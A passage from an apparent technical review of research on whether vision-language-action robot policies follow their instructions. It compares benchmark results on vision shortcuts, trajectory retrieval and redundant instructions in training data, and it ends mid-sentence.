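| Impossible spatial relation | 92.4 | 97.6 | 92.4 |

The largest difference from the normal score is 7.0 points. Zhang and colleagues call this *linguistic blindness*, and it would be dangerous in a robot that has to stay within its user's limits.

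These tests are weaker evidence about how the robot chooses its task. A person asked for the white bowl in a kitchen with only black ones might well hand over a black one. The LIBERO demonstrations all show completed tasks, so the policy never saw a robot decline a request. A policy that took every word into account and then did the nearest feasible thing could produce much the same scores. The tests show that the policies do not check whether a request makes sense. Testing whether the scene overrides the instruction requires a request that the robot can carry out.

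### Feasible requests for a different task

Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", made similar swaps in other instructions, and changed the condition for success to match. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) looked at which parts of an instruction a policy fails to follow. They wrote 59 new instructions for unchanged LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. With 20 trials per task, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

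| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | π0.5 successes | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of object to move | 38 | 223 of 760 | 29.3 |
| The destination | 13 | 0 of 260 | 0.0 |
| Which of several similar objects to move | 5 | 11 of 100 | 11.0 |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 19 of 60 | 31.7 |

Some of the requests that π0.5 never completed combined familiar parts. In LIBERO-Spatial, the demonstrations always put the bowl on the plate. π0.5 had also learned to put a bowl on a stove in LIBERO-Goal, where it succeeded in 97% of trials. Yet when asked to put the bowl on the stove in a LIBERO-Spatial scene, it failed all 80 times. This is what we would expect if the scene, not the instruction, determined where the model puts the bowl.

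Hou and Zhao counted only completed tasks, however, so a robot that put the bowl on the plate scored the same as one that dropped it on the way to the stove. Their figures for other models are even harder to interpret. π0's success rate fell from 48.3% on the original tasks to 8.6% on the new ones, but in Fang and colleagues' tests π0 succeeded at 94.2% of ordinary LIBERO tasks, so Hou and Zhao's copy was evidently performing poorly even on the original tasks.

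LIBERO-CF, released in 2026, records what the robot does when it doesn't follow the instruction. Its 50 tasks pair LIBERO scenes with feasible new instructions. Fang and colleagues ran each task 50 times with the official versions of three policies fine-tuned on LIBERO. Each cell in this table gives the grounding rate followed by the biased rate, which is based here on contact with the training task's object.

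| Suite and what it asks for | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial, 15 tasks: objects previously in the background | 6.8 / 84.7 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 39.3 / 61.3 |
| CF-Object, 10 tasks: a different object | 2.0 / 99.6 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 11.4 / 68.8 |
| CF-Long, 10 tasks: longer tasks with new targets | 4.0 / 62.9 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 51.6 / 58.4 |
| CF-OOD, 15 tasks: objects absent from fine-tuning | 6.0 / 87.3 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 |
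| Average of the suites | 4.7 / 83.6 | 28.8 / 63.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 |

Since one trial can count towards both rates, they can add up to more than 100%, as π0.5's do on CF-Long. The averages add up to less than 100%, so some trials involved neither object. For OpenVLA-OFT this happened in at least 12% of trials.

The best evidence for the vision shortcut is that the robots often went beyond touching familiar objects and completed the training task instead of the instructed one. On average, OpenVLA-OFT completed the training task in 78.6% of trials and the instructed task in 0.4%. The corresponding figures were 45.0% and 9.6% for π0, and 60.9% and 13.2% for π0.5. These policies could complete a whole task, so they did not lack motor skill in general.

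However, the strength of the effect varies a great deal. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the named object almost twice as often as the familiar one. A fourth policy, the 0.9-billion-parameter X-VLA, completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials on CF-Long and the training task in only 9.1%, but it never completed an instructed task on CF-Object.

Fang and colleagues also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials on CF-Spatial tasks. With no instruction, most grasps were around the training task's object. With a counterfactual instruction, they were spread around both that object and the one the instruction named, so the instruction redirected only some of the grasps.

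### Removing the familiar object

A robot might fail a counterfactual instruction because it can't grip the requested object or never learned the word for it. To test these explanations, Fang and colleagues repeated the CF-Spatial instructions after removing the training task's object from the scene.

| Percentage of trials | Named object touched: before → after removal | Instructed task completed: before → after removal |
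|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 → 31.9 | 1.1 → 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 → 92.7 | 34.4 → 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 → 68.5 | 24.4 → 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 → 64.4 | 20.0 → 40.0 |

Average success doubled with the same policies and instructions, so missing skill cannot be the whole explanation for the earlier failures.

The instruction may not have guided every additional success in the cleared scenes. With its usual target gone, a robot might go for any other object it could pick up, and with fewer objects present, it is more likely to pick the right one by chance. Running the cleared scenes with a blank instruction would help separate these successes from those guided by the instruction. The policies still failed in 60% of trials on average, and lack of skill may explain many of these failures.

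### Tests on a real robot

Fang and colleagues then tested π0.5 on a real arm. They started from a version already trained on DROID, a large and varied collection of robot recordings, and fine-tuned it on scenes with three possible tasks each. In each scene they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of the other two, except that they recorded none for the Rubik's Cube or the basketball. They ran ten trials per instruction and randomized the objects' positions.

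| Task with 20 demonstrations | New request | Attempted the request | Succeeded | Attempted the training task | Another choice or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke | Sprite | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fanta | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Pick up the tape | Mustard | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| | Pringles | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick up the middle cup | Left cup | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| | Right cup | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
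| Pick up the corn can on the table | Can on the plate | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| | Can in the bowl | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Stack the cups | Cup on the plate | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Cup in the basket | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the cup | Rubik's Cube | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| | Basketball | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total of 120 trials | | 81 | 46 | 24 | 15 |

π0.5 ignored instructions much less often here than in the simulator. It attempted the requested task in about two thirds of the trials and the training task in a fifth (24 trials). Fifteen of those 24 trials involved the three identical cups, where only the words "left" and "right" identified the target. With the cans and the basket, the robot usually started the requested task but often failed to finish it.

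The single demonstrations probably helped. In a follow-up, the researchers varied how many demonstrations the policy received for four of these requests. With no demonstrations, it never succeeded with the left cup, the right cup or the basket, and it put the cup on the plate in three of ten trials. With two, it succeeded eight times each with the basket and the plate, but only four times with the left cup and twice with the right.

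Against that background, π0.5's successes with the cube and the basketball are good evidence for transfer from earlier training. It picked up the cube in five of ten trials and the basketball in six, although neither object appeared in the fine-tuning data. Fang and colleagues classify four of the five failures with the cube as counterfactual failures. In three of those four, however, the robot picked up the basketball. A habit learned from the demonstrations cannot explain that, since none of them involved the basketball, and the robot may have confused the two new objects. The failures with the basketball fit the vision shortcut better, since the robot picked up the familiar cup all three times it chose the wrong object.

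The real robot's clearest failure to follow instructions came in a longer task. The demonstrations showed an apple and then a banana being placed on a tray. When the robot was told to put only the apple on the tray, it added the banana too in eight of ten trials.

### A sensible default or neglect?

With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds at 69.1% of ordinary LIBERO tasks on average, π0.5 at 51.7% and π0 at 18.5%. Fang and colleagues treat these scores as evidence of the vision shortcut. But a blank instruction, like a nonsense one, has no correct response, so even a policy that obeyed every real instruction could perform the scene's usual task when given a blank one. In the Bayesian formula, removing the instruction *ℓ* leaves only P(*a* | *o*), the probability of an action given the observation.

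Scores with blank instructions are also a poor guide to how a policy handles real requests. π0 keeps far less of its performance without text than π0.5 does, yet on LIBERO-CF the two go for the familiar object about equally often. The counterfactual instructions are stronger evidence of neglect because they gave the robot something clear and feasible to do.

A more serious limitation is that all the simulated policies in LIBERO-CF, ICBench and LangGap had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, where most scenes appear with only one task. Their failures show that narrow fine-tuning can lead a policy to select its task from the scene rather than the instruction. They do not show whether policies without narrow fine-tuning have the same problem. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 often selected the requested object in unfamiliar kitchens.

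If models ignore instructions because each training scene has only one task, demonstrating several tasks in each scene should help. Hou and Zhao tested this on a small scale with π0.5. After they trained it on demonstrations of five new LIBERO-Spatial tasks and one original task, its success rate on the five new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they trained it on the same five tasks and all 40 original tasks, its success rate on the five was only 4%, even though it had practiced them. Including a few alternative tasks in training data made up mostly of one-task scenes therefore helped little.

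Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, went further and built a whole benchmark from scenes with several tasks. It has 75 training tasks but only six kinds of starting scene. They measure how much the scene leaves open with

H(*T* | *S*) = −Σₛ p(*s*) Σₜ p(*t* | *s*) log₂ p(*t* | *s*),

the average uncertainty about the task *T* once one knows the starting scene *S*. This is 3.78 bits for RoboFollow and 0.88 bits for the four LIBERO suites together, with LIBERO-Goal contributing nearly all of the latter. A vision shortcut can't work well when one scene goes with as many as 16 tasks.

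Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on these scenes and gave each an *intent score*, which measures whether the robot attempts the correct task, even if it fails. They then changed the layout by swapping objects' positions, or kept the layout and recombined familiar words into new instructions.

| π0.5, intent score (%) | Training tasks | Training tasks, blank instruction | Objects swapped | New instruction |
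|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 16.0 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Color, size, shape and action | 100.0 | 16.6 | 77.5 | 32.4 |
| Route and orientation | 85.0 | 6.4 | 66.9 | 30.0 |
| Order, negation and conditions | 84.1 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 33.6 |

On the training tasks, π0.5 did well with instructions and badly without them. Its intent score averaged 55.7% with instructions and 12.3% without them across all conditions, including one that combined both changes. The instruction clearly selected the task in these scenes, so π0.5 does not always rely on the vision shortcut. Its reliance seems to depend on how well the training scenes predict the task.

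But removing the shortcut did not make π0.5 good at new instructions. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task in one group of scenes left the gap between training tasks and new instructions at about 55 points. In a small test on a real robot, the robot succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones, though the two sets of tasks were not matched in difficulty.

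π0 gave the most puzzling result. Its intent score for spatial relations was 98.2% on the training tasks, which it could not have reached from the scene alone. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions and left the instructions as they were, it fell to 0.0%. π0 must have used the words to choose among the practiced tasks, but it did not use them to find the object they now described. Guo and colleagues suspect that policies like this one treat the instruction as a shallow identifier for a task.

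## The view that an instruction retrieves a movement learned in training

π0's results in RoboFollow suggest that a robot can depend on its instruction without connecting the words to anything in view. A third reading of the evidence explains this as *trajectory retrieval*: the instruction works as a key that calls up a trained movement. A robot that has learned to reach to the back left when it receives the word "butter" will succeed until somebody puts the milk there.

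Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe the difference with two idealized policies. The first ties the words to the scene:

π_ground(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *g*(*o*, *r*(*ℓ*))).

Here *r*(*ℓ*) is the thing the instruction refers to, and *g* finds that thing in the current observation *o*. The second policy only looks up a task:

π_lookup(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *k*(*ℓ*)), with *k*(*ℓ*) = arg minⱼ *d*(*f*(*ℓ*), *f*(*ℓ*ⱼ)).

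The function *f* turns an instruction into an internal representation, and *d* measures how far apart two representations are. The training instruction nearest to the new instruction *ℓ* is *k*(*ℓ*), and the robot performs the movement paired with it in training. Such a policy works well on reworded instructions, because a paraphrase is usually still nearest to the original instruction.

A policy can still use its cameras to adjust a retrieved movement, so retrieval need not mean replaying fixed coordinates. *Affordance Field Intervention* (Xu, Wang and colleagues) uses the term "memory trap" for the broader failure in which a VLA reproduces a memorized trajectory after the scene has changed.

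### What each view predicts when an object moves

The vision shortcut and trajectory retrieval often send the arm to the same place. Suppose the butter was at the back left in every demonstration of picking it up, and someone now swaps it with the milk and asks for the butter. A policy that relies on the scene may reach to the back left because the usual task happens there, while a policy that retrieves a movement reaches there because "butter" was always paired with that movement in training.

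To separate the two views, the experimenter has to request an object that stands away from its own training place.

| What the experimenter does | Words tied to what is in view | Vision shortcut | Trajectory retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the named object with another | Named object in its new place | Named object's old place | Named object's old place |
| Keeps the scene and requests another object | Requested object | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's place in its own training scenes |

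In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on six VLAs with five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In the first test, five of the models closed the gripper at the named object's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 trials and on the moved object in 42. Fourteen of those 42 are ambiguous because the object had been moved to a spot where the targets of other training tasks are placed.

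The second test included SmolVLA and TurboVLA, two lightweight policies, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces action tokens.

| Where the gripper first closed | Trials | Place of the usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
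| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA behaved as the vision shortcut predicts. The three π policies responded to the instruction, since changing the words changed where the arm went. But in 545 of 600 trials the arm went to where the requested object had been in training, and it went to the object itself in only two.

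This result makes LIBERO-CF, which Fang and colleagues present as evidence of scene-driven failures, harder to interpret. The target in a LIBERO-Object task is always at one of two positions, so a robot that retrieves the movement for a newly requested object will sometimes reach the scene's usual target instead. The biased rate counts that contact. Some of π0.5's contacts with familiar objects may therefore have been caused by the instruction rather than the scene.

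Vision still had some influence on where π0.5 reached. Zhang, Li and colleagues moved three LIBERO-Goal objects and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached the object in every trial when it had been moved less than 20 cm, in 55% of trials at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% beyond that. π0 reached it in 42.5% of trials at the shortest distances and in none at longer ones. The researchers suggest that camera input refines a retrieved movement near its end but often fails to redirect it across the table.

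They also have evidence that the instruction overrides π0.5's visual input. When they blocked the action expert's direct access to the instruction, the robot grasped the moved object first in 64 of 200 trials, up from 29, on a stricter count that excludes ambiguous cases.

### Recombining colors and positions

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a word can trigger the wrong movement even though the robot learned the right one in training. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot must choose between two objects based on an instruction that gives the correct one's position ("top" or "bottom") or color ("red" or "blue"). The training data cover all the objects and places, and the test changes only which instruction goes with which layout.

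During training, "red" accompanied a downward movement. In the test of color words, the red object is at the top and the blue one at the bottom. A robot that finds the red object will move up, while one that has linked "red" to the downward movement will move down and grasp the blue object.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which each policy grasped the correct object. GR00T-N1.6 belongs to a family of VLAs from NVIDIA, and Being-H0.5 is another recent VLA.

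| GR00T-N1.6 / Being-H0.5 / π0.5 | Correct object at the top | Correct object at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Position words | "top": 100 / 100 / 65 | "bottom": 100 / 30 / 50 |
| Color words | "red": 5 / 95 / 70 | "blue": 5 / 45 / 35 |

A robot that always grasped one of the objects while ignoring the words would average 50% across each row, but GR00T-N1.6 averaged 5% on color words. It scored 100% on position words, so it could evidently grasp, and the simplest explanation is that the color words led it to the wrong object. The score for "blue" also fits this explanation, because if "red" was paired with moving down in training, "blue" was paired with moving up.

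Being-H0.5, by contrast, did well whenever the correct object was at the top and poorly when it was at the bottom, which suggests a bias toward the upper object that the instructions only partly offset.

π0.5 often stopped early. The researchers suggest that "red" calls for a downward movement while the image calls for an upward one, and that the two cancel out. This is only a hypothesis, and scores near 50% are hard to interpret for a robot that sometimes stalls. All the scores are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 trials per cell, so the smaller differences may be noise.

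### Performing the wrong familiar task

If instructions retrieve movements learned in training, a robot that fails to follow a new instruction should often perform some other task from its training, and not always the usual one for that scene. Chen and colleagues looked for this behavior in the released LIBERO versions of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7.

They first had to correct an error in LIBERO-PRO. For modified tasks, the benchmark's released code gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the new one. This error may partly explain the near-zero scores that Zhou and colleagues reported on modified tasks. With the correct instructions, the policies succeeded more often, though still far less often than on the training tasks. Each score below comes from 500 trials.

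| Success rate (%), π0.5 / GR00T-N1.7 | Training task | Reworded | Positions exchanged | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 / 93.6 | 98.0 / 88.8 | 46.6 / 1.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 |
| Object | 98.6 / 95.6 | 99.0 / 97.6 | 18.2 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 9.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 / 94.2 | 94.6 / 93.8 | 34.2 / 2.2 | 21.2 / 10.0 |
| Long | 91.8 / 89.0 | 90.8 / 88.4 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 10.2 |

A scripted program that knew the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 trials of the new LIBERO-Object tasks, so the tasks were feasible.

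An annotator then watched 381 trials in which π0.5 faced a changed instruction or scene. The robot performed the original task in 52% of them, another training task in 15% and a mixture of familiar movements in 1%. It followed the change, at least approximately, in 27% and did nothing coherent in 4%. Some of the changes hardly altered the required movement. In 87% of the other trials, the robot made a familiar movement that did not fit the request. A second annotator labeled 117 of the 381 trials and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the robot was repeating something familiar.

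LIBERO-Goal provides the best evidence, because all ten of its tasks begin from the same scene. In 44 of its 120 trials, the robot performed a training task other than the original. When the researchers changed several parts of the instruction at once, the robot performed another training task in 21 of 30 trials, the original in seven and the requested one in none. The scene could not have determined which other task the robot performed. The robot probably relied on the words even when it repeated the original task, since the image fits all ten tasks equally well.

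In another test, the researchers kept the instruction for a LIBERO-Object task but put a different object in the target's usual place, and then moved that object 10 cm. In all nine trials, the robot followed the wrong object to its new position. This rules out blind replay of coordinates. But the instruction was the one that normally went with the scene, so this test alone cannot distinguish trajectory retrieval from a vision shortcut.

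### Instructions about how to move

If an instruction only retrieves a movement learned in training, it should be little help in adjusting how the robot performs the task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, distinguish *what-level* instructions, which specify the task ("put the carrot on the plate"), from *how-level* instructions, which specify how to carry it out ("grasp the carrot by its green end").

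The researchers tested five VLAs on simulated tasks with a WidowX arm. After each failure, a vision-language model used the video and simulator data to write a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers then repeated the trial from the same starting state with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction, and with an inverted correction that reversed the advice, for example by replacing "left" with "right". A policy that used the advice should recover most often with the correction and least often with the inverted one.

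| Failures recovered (%) | Failures | New attempt | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The comparison with a new attempt is not quite fair, because the corrected trials kept the random seed that had already led to failure. Comparing correct advice with its opposite avoids this problem. None of the five models did significantly better with the correct advice, but four did slightly better, so a small effect remains possible.

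Extra text could also lower success rates. In another experiment, a second model monitored the robot and regularly added advice about its next step. The average rate fell from 69.4% to 56.5% for the general VLAs and from 62.8% to 45.8% for the other two. The advice clearly affected the movements, but some of it may have been wrong.

Park and colleagues suspect that, because of how the training data is labeled, the policy may learn to use the instruction mainly to identify the task. A typical recording shows the robot approaching, grasping and carrying an object, but the same instruction covers every moment. The instruction therefore cannot explain why the action changes during the recording.

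To test this hypothesis, the researchers divided 43,771 existing recordings into segments and added a sentence to each segment describing the robot's movement. They then compared the robot's path after a correction with its path after the opposite correction. With policies trained with the new sentences, the robot moved further in the direction given in the correction in about 84% of cases. With control policies that had the same amount of training on the original instructions, it did so in about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

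This supports the hypothesis, but the improvement was narrow. Most of the added sentences described directions of movement, and few mentioned parts of objects. When the task required grasping a particular end of the carrot, the policies trained with these sentences chose the correct end in only 35% of successful grasps. The policies may have learned more labels for movements without learning to apply new words to what is in view. The experiment also changed the labels' content and timing together, so it cannot show which mattered.

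### Why one model can show both shortcuts

In most LIBERO suites, the instruction identifies the training task as well as the scene does. A policy can therefore fit the demonstrations by using either cue or a mixture of the two, without locating the named object. π0.5 showed such a mixture in the test of six VLAs, where it went to the scene's usual place in 36 trials and to the requested object's position in training in 157.

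A policy can also use different cues in different tasks. The three models from the color test learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 0% to 15% of trials and tended to start with the burger. Every demonstration had begun with the burger, so the first step in training never depended on the instruction. GR00T-N1.6 thus used a color word to select its movement in the color test, but tended to repeat the first step from training when packing food.

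OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both learned from LIBERO demonstrations, yet one followed the scene and the other followed the instruction. Differences in their design or earlier training probably matter, as well as the demonstrations.

Changing the demonstrations can still make a model rely less on retrieved movements. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations with a real UR5e arm, which had to put one of four named objects in a box. When every demonstration used the same layout, the object's name was enough to determine where to reach, and the robot succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials with the objects and box in new positions. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30 of 40, and in 35 when each training step also paired demonstrations of the same instruction from different layouts. The varied layouts also gave the robot practice at reaching over more of the table,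 so part of the gain may come from better motor skill.

The benefit depended on which distinctions the new data required the policy to make. After similar training in simulation, π0.5 went to the old destination instead of the new one it was given in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. But when the instruction named a different object to pick up, the robot still took the bowl. Every instruction in that suite's training data named the bowl, so the policy could fit the data without using that word.

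### What a defender of instruction following could reply

Much of this evidence comes from policies fine-tuned on scenes where each object has a fixed place. Retrieval is much less plausible when objects move around and the robot has no stored movement for the requested object. In Fang and colleagues' tests on a real arm, π0.5 often picked up a Rubik's Cube or a basketball on request, though neither was among the objects it had practiced with. A policy that only retrieved learned movements would have reached for a practiced object instead, so π0.5 must have connected the new words to the scene at least some of the time.

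A defender could also object that a familiar-looking mistake does not prove that the robot retrieved a learned movement. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a plate on the cabinet and π0.5 puts the bowl there. The robot may have retrieved the bowl task, or it may have interpreted the destination correctly and the object incorrectly. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and use "retrieval-like" only to mean that the behavior resembles a demonstrated task. The objection is weaker against the test of six VLAs. Confusing butter with milk would lead a robot to the milk, and wouldn't explain why it would reach for the spot where butter stood in other scenes.

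The best reply may be that π0.5 can often find the named object but fails to act on that information. Zhang, Li and colleagues strengthened the signal that reaches the action expert through the image and weakened the one that comes directly from the instruction. They did not retrain the policy or give it the objects' locations. In LIBERO-Object scenes where objects had swapped positions, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. When the target was the milk, the number of trials with a correct first grasp rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. Results for the barbecue sauce did not improve, and internal measurements gave little sign that π0.5 could locate it by name.

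## Whether the training data make the instruction redundant

On LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT followed the scene while π0 used the instruction to retrieve a movement, but both had learned mostly from demonstrations in which the scene and the instruction indicated the same task. Several research groups argue that a policy learns little from its instructions because the images in the demonstrations already contain nearly everything the instructions could add. Researchers can state this claim precisely using information theory, and test it by changing the demonstrations and checking whether the robot begins to follow instructions.

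### How much an instruction can add

The relevant quantity is the *conditional mutual information* between the instruction and the actions. It is the average number of bits that the actions reveal about the instruction to someone who has already seen the camera image. Lian and colleagues write it as

I(*ℓ*; *a* | *o*) = H(*ℓ* | *o*) − H(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*) ≤ H(*ℓ* | *o*).

H(*ℓ* | *o*) is the uncertainty about the instruction *ℓ* given the scene *o*, and H(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*) is the uncertainty left when the actions *a* are also known. The second quantity cannot be negative, so the actions can add at most H(*ℓ* | *o*) of information about the instruction. If the scene determines the instruction, H(*ℓ* | *o*) is zero and the actions add no information about it.

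This is the same quantity as the drop in the lowest possible training loss introduced earlier, H(*a* | *o*) − H(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*).

Suppose 100 demonstrations start from the same view of a mug on a counter. In 95 of them the instruction is "mug in sink", and in five it is "mug on shelf". Then

H(*ℓ* | *o*) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

| Demonstrations (sink / shelf) | Uncertainty about the instruction | Demonstrations matched by always choosing the sink |
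|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 95 / 5 | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 50 / 50 | 1 bit | 50% |

With the 95/5 split, the instruction is not redundant. A policy that doesn't use the text can do no better than assign the shelf movement a probability of 5%, which gives a loss of about 4.3 bits on each shelf demonstration. Training therefore still favors using the text, but about three quarters of the reduction in loss comes from the shelf demonstrations, which are only 5% of the data. A developer who tested the robot on the same mixture could see 95% success from a policy that never put the mug on the shelf.

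This calculation covers only the first image. Once the arm has moved towards the sink, the task is clear from the image alone. If each demonstration has 100 frames and the arm's direction is clear after ten, the average uncertainty over all frames falls from 0.29 to 0.029 bits. Even with the 50/50 split, the average is only 0.1 bits. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes the same imbalance in real datasets, where one instruction may cover hundreds or thousands of image-action pairs. But the robot's actions during the few ambiguous frames determine where the mug ends up, so a policy can predict most of a demonstration very well and still choose the wrong destination.

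*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* estimates this uncertainty with a classifier trained to guess the instruction from one random frame of a demonstration. For LIBERO-Object, which has ten instructions, the estimated H(*ℓ* | *o*) was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, or practically zero. For the paper's own simulated pick-and-place dataset, which has 75 instructions, it was 0.072. That is still very low, given that each scene contained four objects and any of them could be the target. Most of the frames presumably showed the arm already moving toward the target, and the classifier may also have memorized particular scenes.

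When H(*ℓ* | *o*) is low, a model can fit the training data without learning to use language, but this does not erase what it learned in pretraining. A network that already moves towards whatever object the user names would match every demonstration in a one-task scene, so reducing the loss would not require it to stop using the instruction.

Fine-tuning may damage that knowledge for other reasons. Lian and colleagues show examples in which their baseline VLA answered text questions with gibberish after ordinary robot training. *APT* (2026) places the problem in the action expert, which usually starts from random weights and so has no existing connection to words for training to preserve. It argues that training from this starting point favors the simpler solution of ignoring the text, and it proposes pretraining the action expert instead.

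### Models trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested how well a policy could perform from images alone by training the same VLA without text on three datasets. Their baseline combined Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, with an action expert like those in NVIDIA's GR00T models.

On 24 RoboCasa tasks, in which a simulated humanoid robot moves kitchen items, the model trained without text succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the normal model in 47.8%. The differences on some individual tasks were large.

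| RoboCasa success rate (%) | Trained without text | Trained with text |
|---|---|---|
| Six tasks that end with closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| Four tasks that move an object from a plate | 42.0 | 58.5 |
| One of those four: from a plate to a bowl | 26.0 | 60.0 |

An open drawer or microwave probably reveals the task, whereas an object on a plate could go to several places. With 50 trials per task, some of the variation must be noise, but a 34-point gap is hard to attribute to noise alone. The instruction evidently mattered for some RoboCasa tasks, though it raised the average by only about three points.

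The results on LIBERO were more clearly split, as expected from the information argument. The model trained without text still did well on the three suites with one task per scene, and its performance dropped sharply only on LIBERO-Goal.

The third experiment used Bridge and Fractal, two large and varied collections of real-robot recordings. The model trained without text reached an action loss of 0.13 on the training data, compared with 0.08 for the normal model. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable and conclude that even varied data allow a vision shortcut. They then tested the model trained without text in SimplerEnv, a simulator that recreates the real robots' setups, and it succeeded in almost none of the trials. They treat this failure as the key evidence for the shortcut.

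The results suggest that the normal model was using its instructions, more than that it had become a vision-only policy. The loss was about 60% higher without the text (0.13 compared with 0.08), so the text helped considerably even on the training data. The normal model also succeeded in 55.2% of the SimplerEnv trials, where it should have failed too if it had become a vision-only policy. The experiment shows that a policy without instructions copes badly with scenes that look unfamiliar. It does not show whether the normal model would do a different task on request in a familiar scene.

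### Adding alternatives to the demonstrations

If models ignore instructions because the training data make them redundant, demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene should reduce the problem. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Linear Decodability* on *world action models*, which are robot policies built on video generators that predict both the robot's actions and how the scene will change. In a simulator, they created pairs of demonstrations with identical starting images but different instructions, such as grasping the red cup or the green cup. After fine-tuning on these pairs, OpenWAM succeeded in 47.76% of trials in scenes held out from training, up from 11.05%. The fine-tuning also gave the model more practice in this simulator, so the paired instructions may not account for the whole gain.

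Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, varied the structure of the demonstrations more directly. They built training sets from two parts, each with its own range of camera viewpoints, object positions and instructions. They then tested each policy with the viewpoints swapped between the two parts. A policy that had learned to infer the task from the viewpoint would attempt the wrong task.

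Their analysis measures how strongly the viewpoint and the task are tied together across the whole dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two parts have no viewpoints or tasks in common, the result is

4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks inside the two parts, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each part, *C* is zero and the tie is perfect. With *C* at 4 bits, it falls to 0.5. More variety inside each part weakens the tie but never removes it, so the parts also have to overlap.

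Simulated experiments with LIBERO-Spatial mostly matched this analysis. As Xing and colleagues widened the range of viewpoints in each part, or brought the two ranges closer together, policies that had always failed the exchanged test began to succeed. This happened with both π0 and a smaller VLA trained from scratch. The robots stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one, so success rates alone would not have shown the early improvement.

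More variety can also lower success. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, the smaller VLA's success on the exchanged test fell to zero. Several tasks had shared each of the original two viewpoints, but now the viewpoint identified the task again. What matters is therefore whether the images predict the instruction, not how varied they are.

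The researchers repeated the experiment with π0 on a real arm. At first, each of two cameras recorded demonstrations with a different object. When the robot received the instruction for one object while using the other object's camera, it often performed the task recorded with that camera. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. In a separate version, they used an image generator to show each original demonstration from the other camera's viewpoint.

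| Training data for π0 | Degree of shortcut learning (human rating) | Success with camera and instruction exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| One object per camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The result with the third object is more interesting because its demonstrations never showed the tested combinations of camera and instruction. They only meant that each camera no longer went with a single task. The gain therefore supports the idea that π0 ignored instructions because they were predictable, though the added demonstrations also gave it more practice from both viewpoints.

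Collecting new demonstrations is expensive, and nobody can return to the original scenes of most public datasets. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, instead generated alternatives for existing recordings. Their method has three steps:

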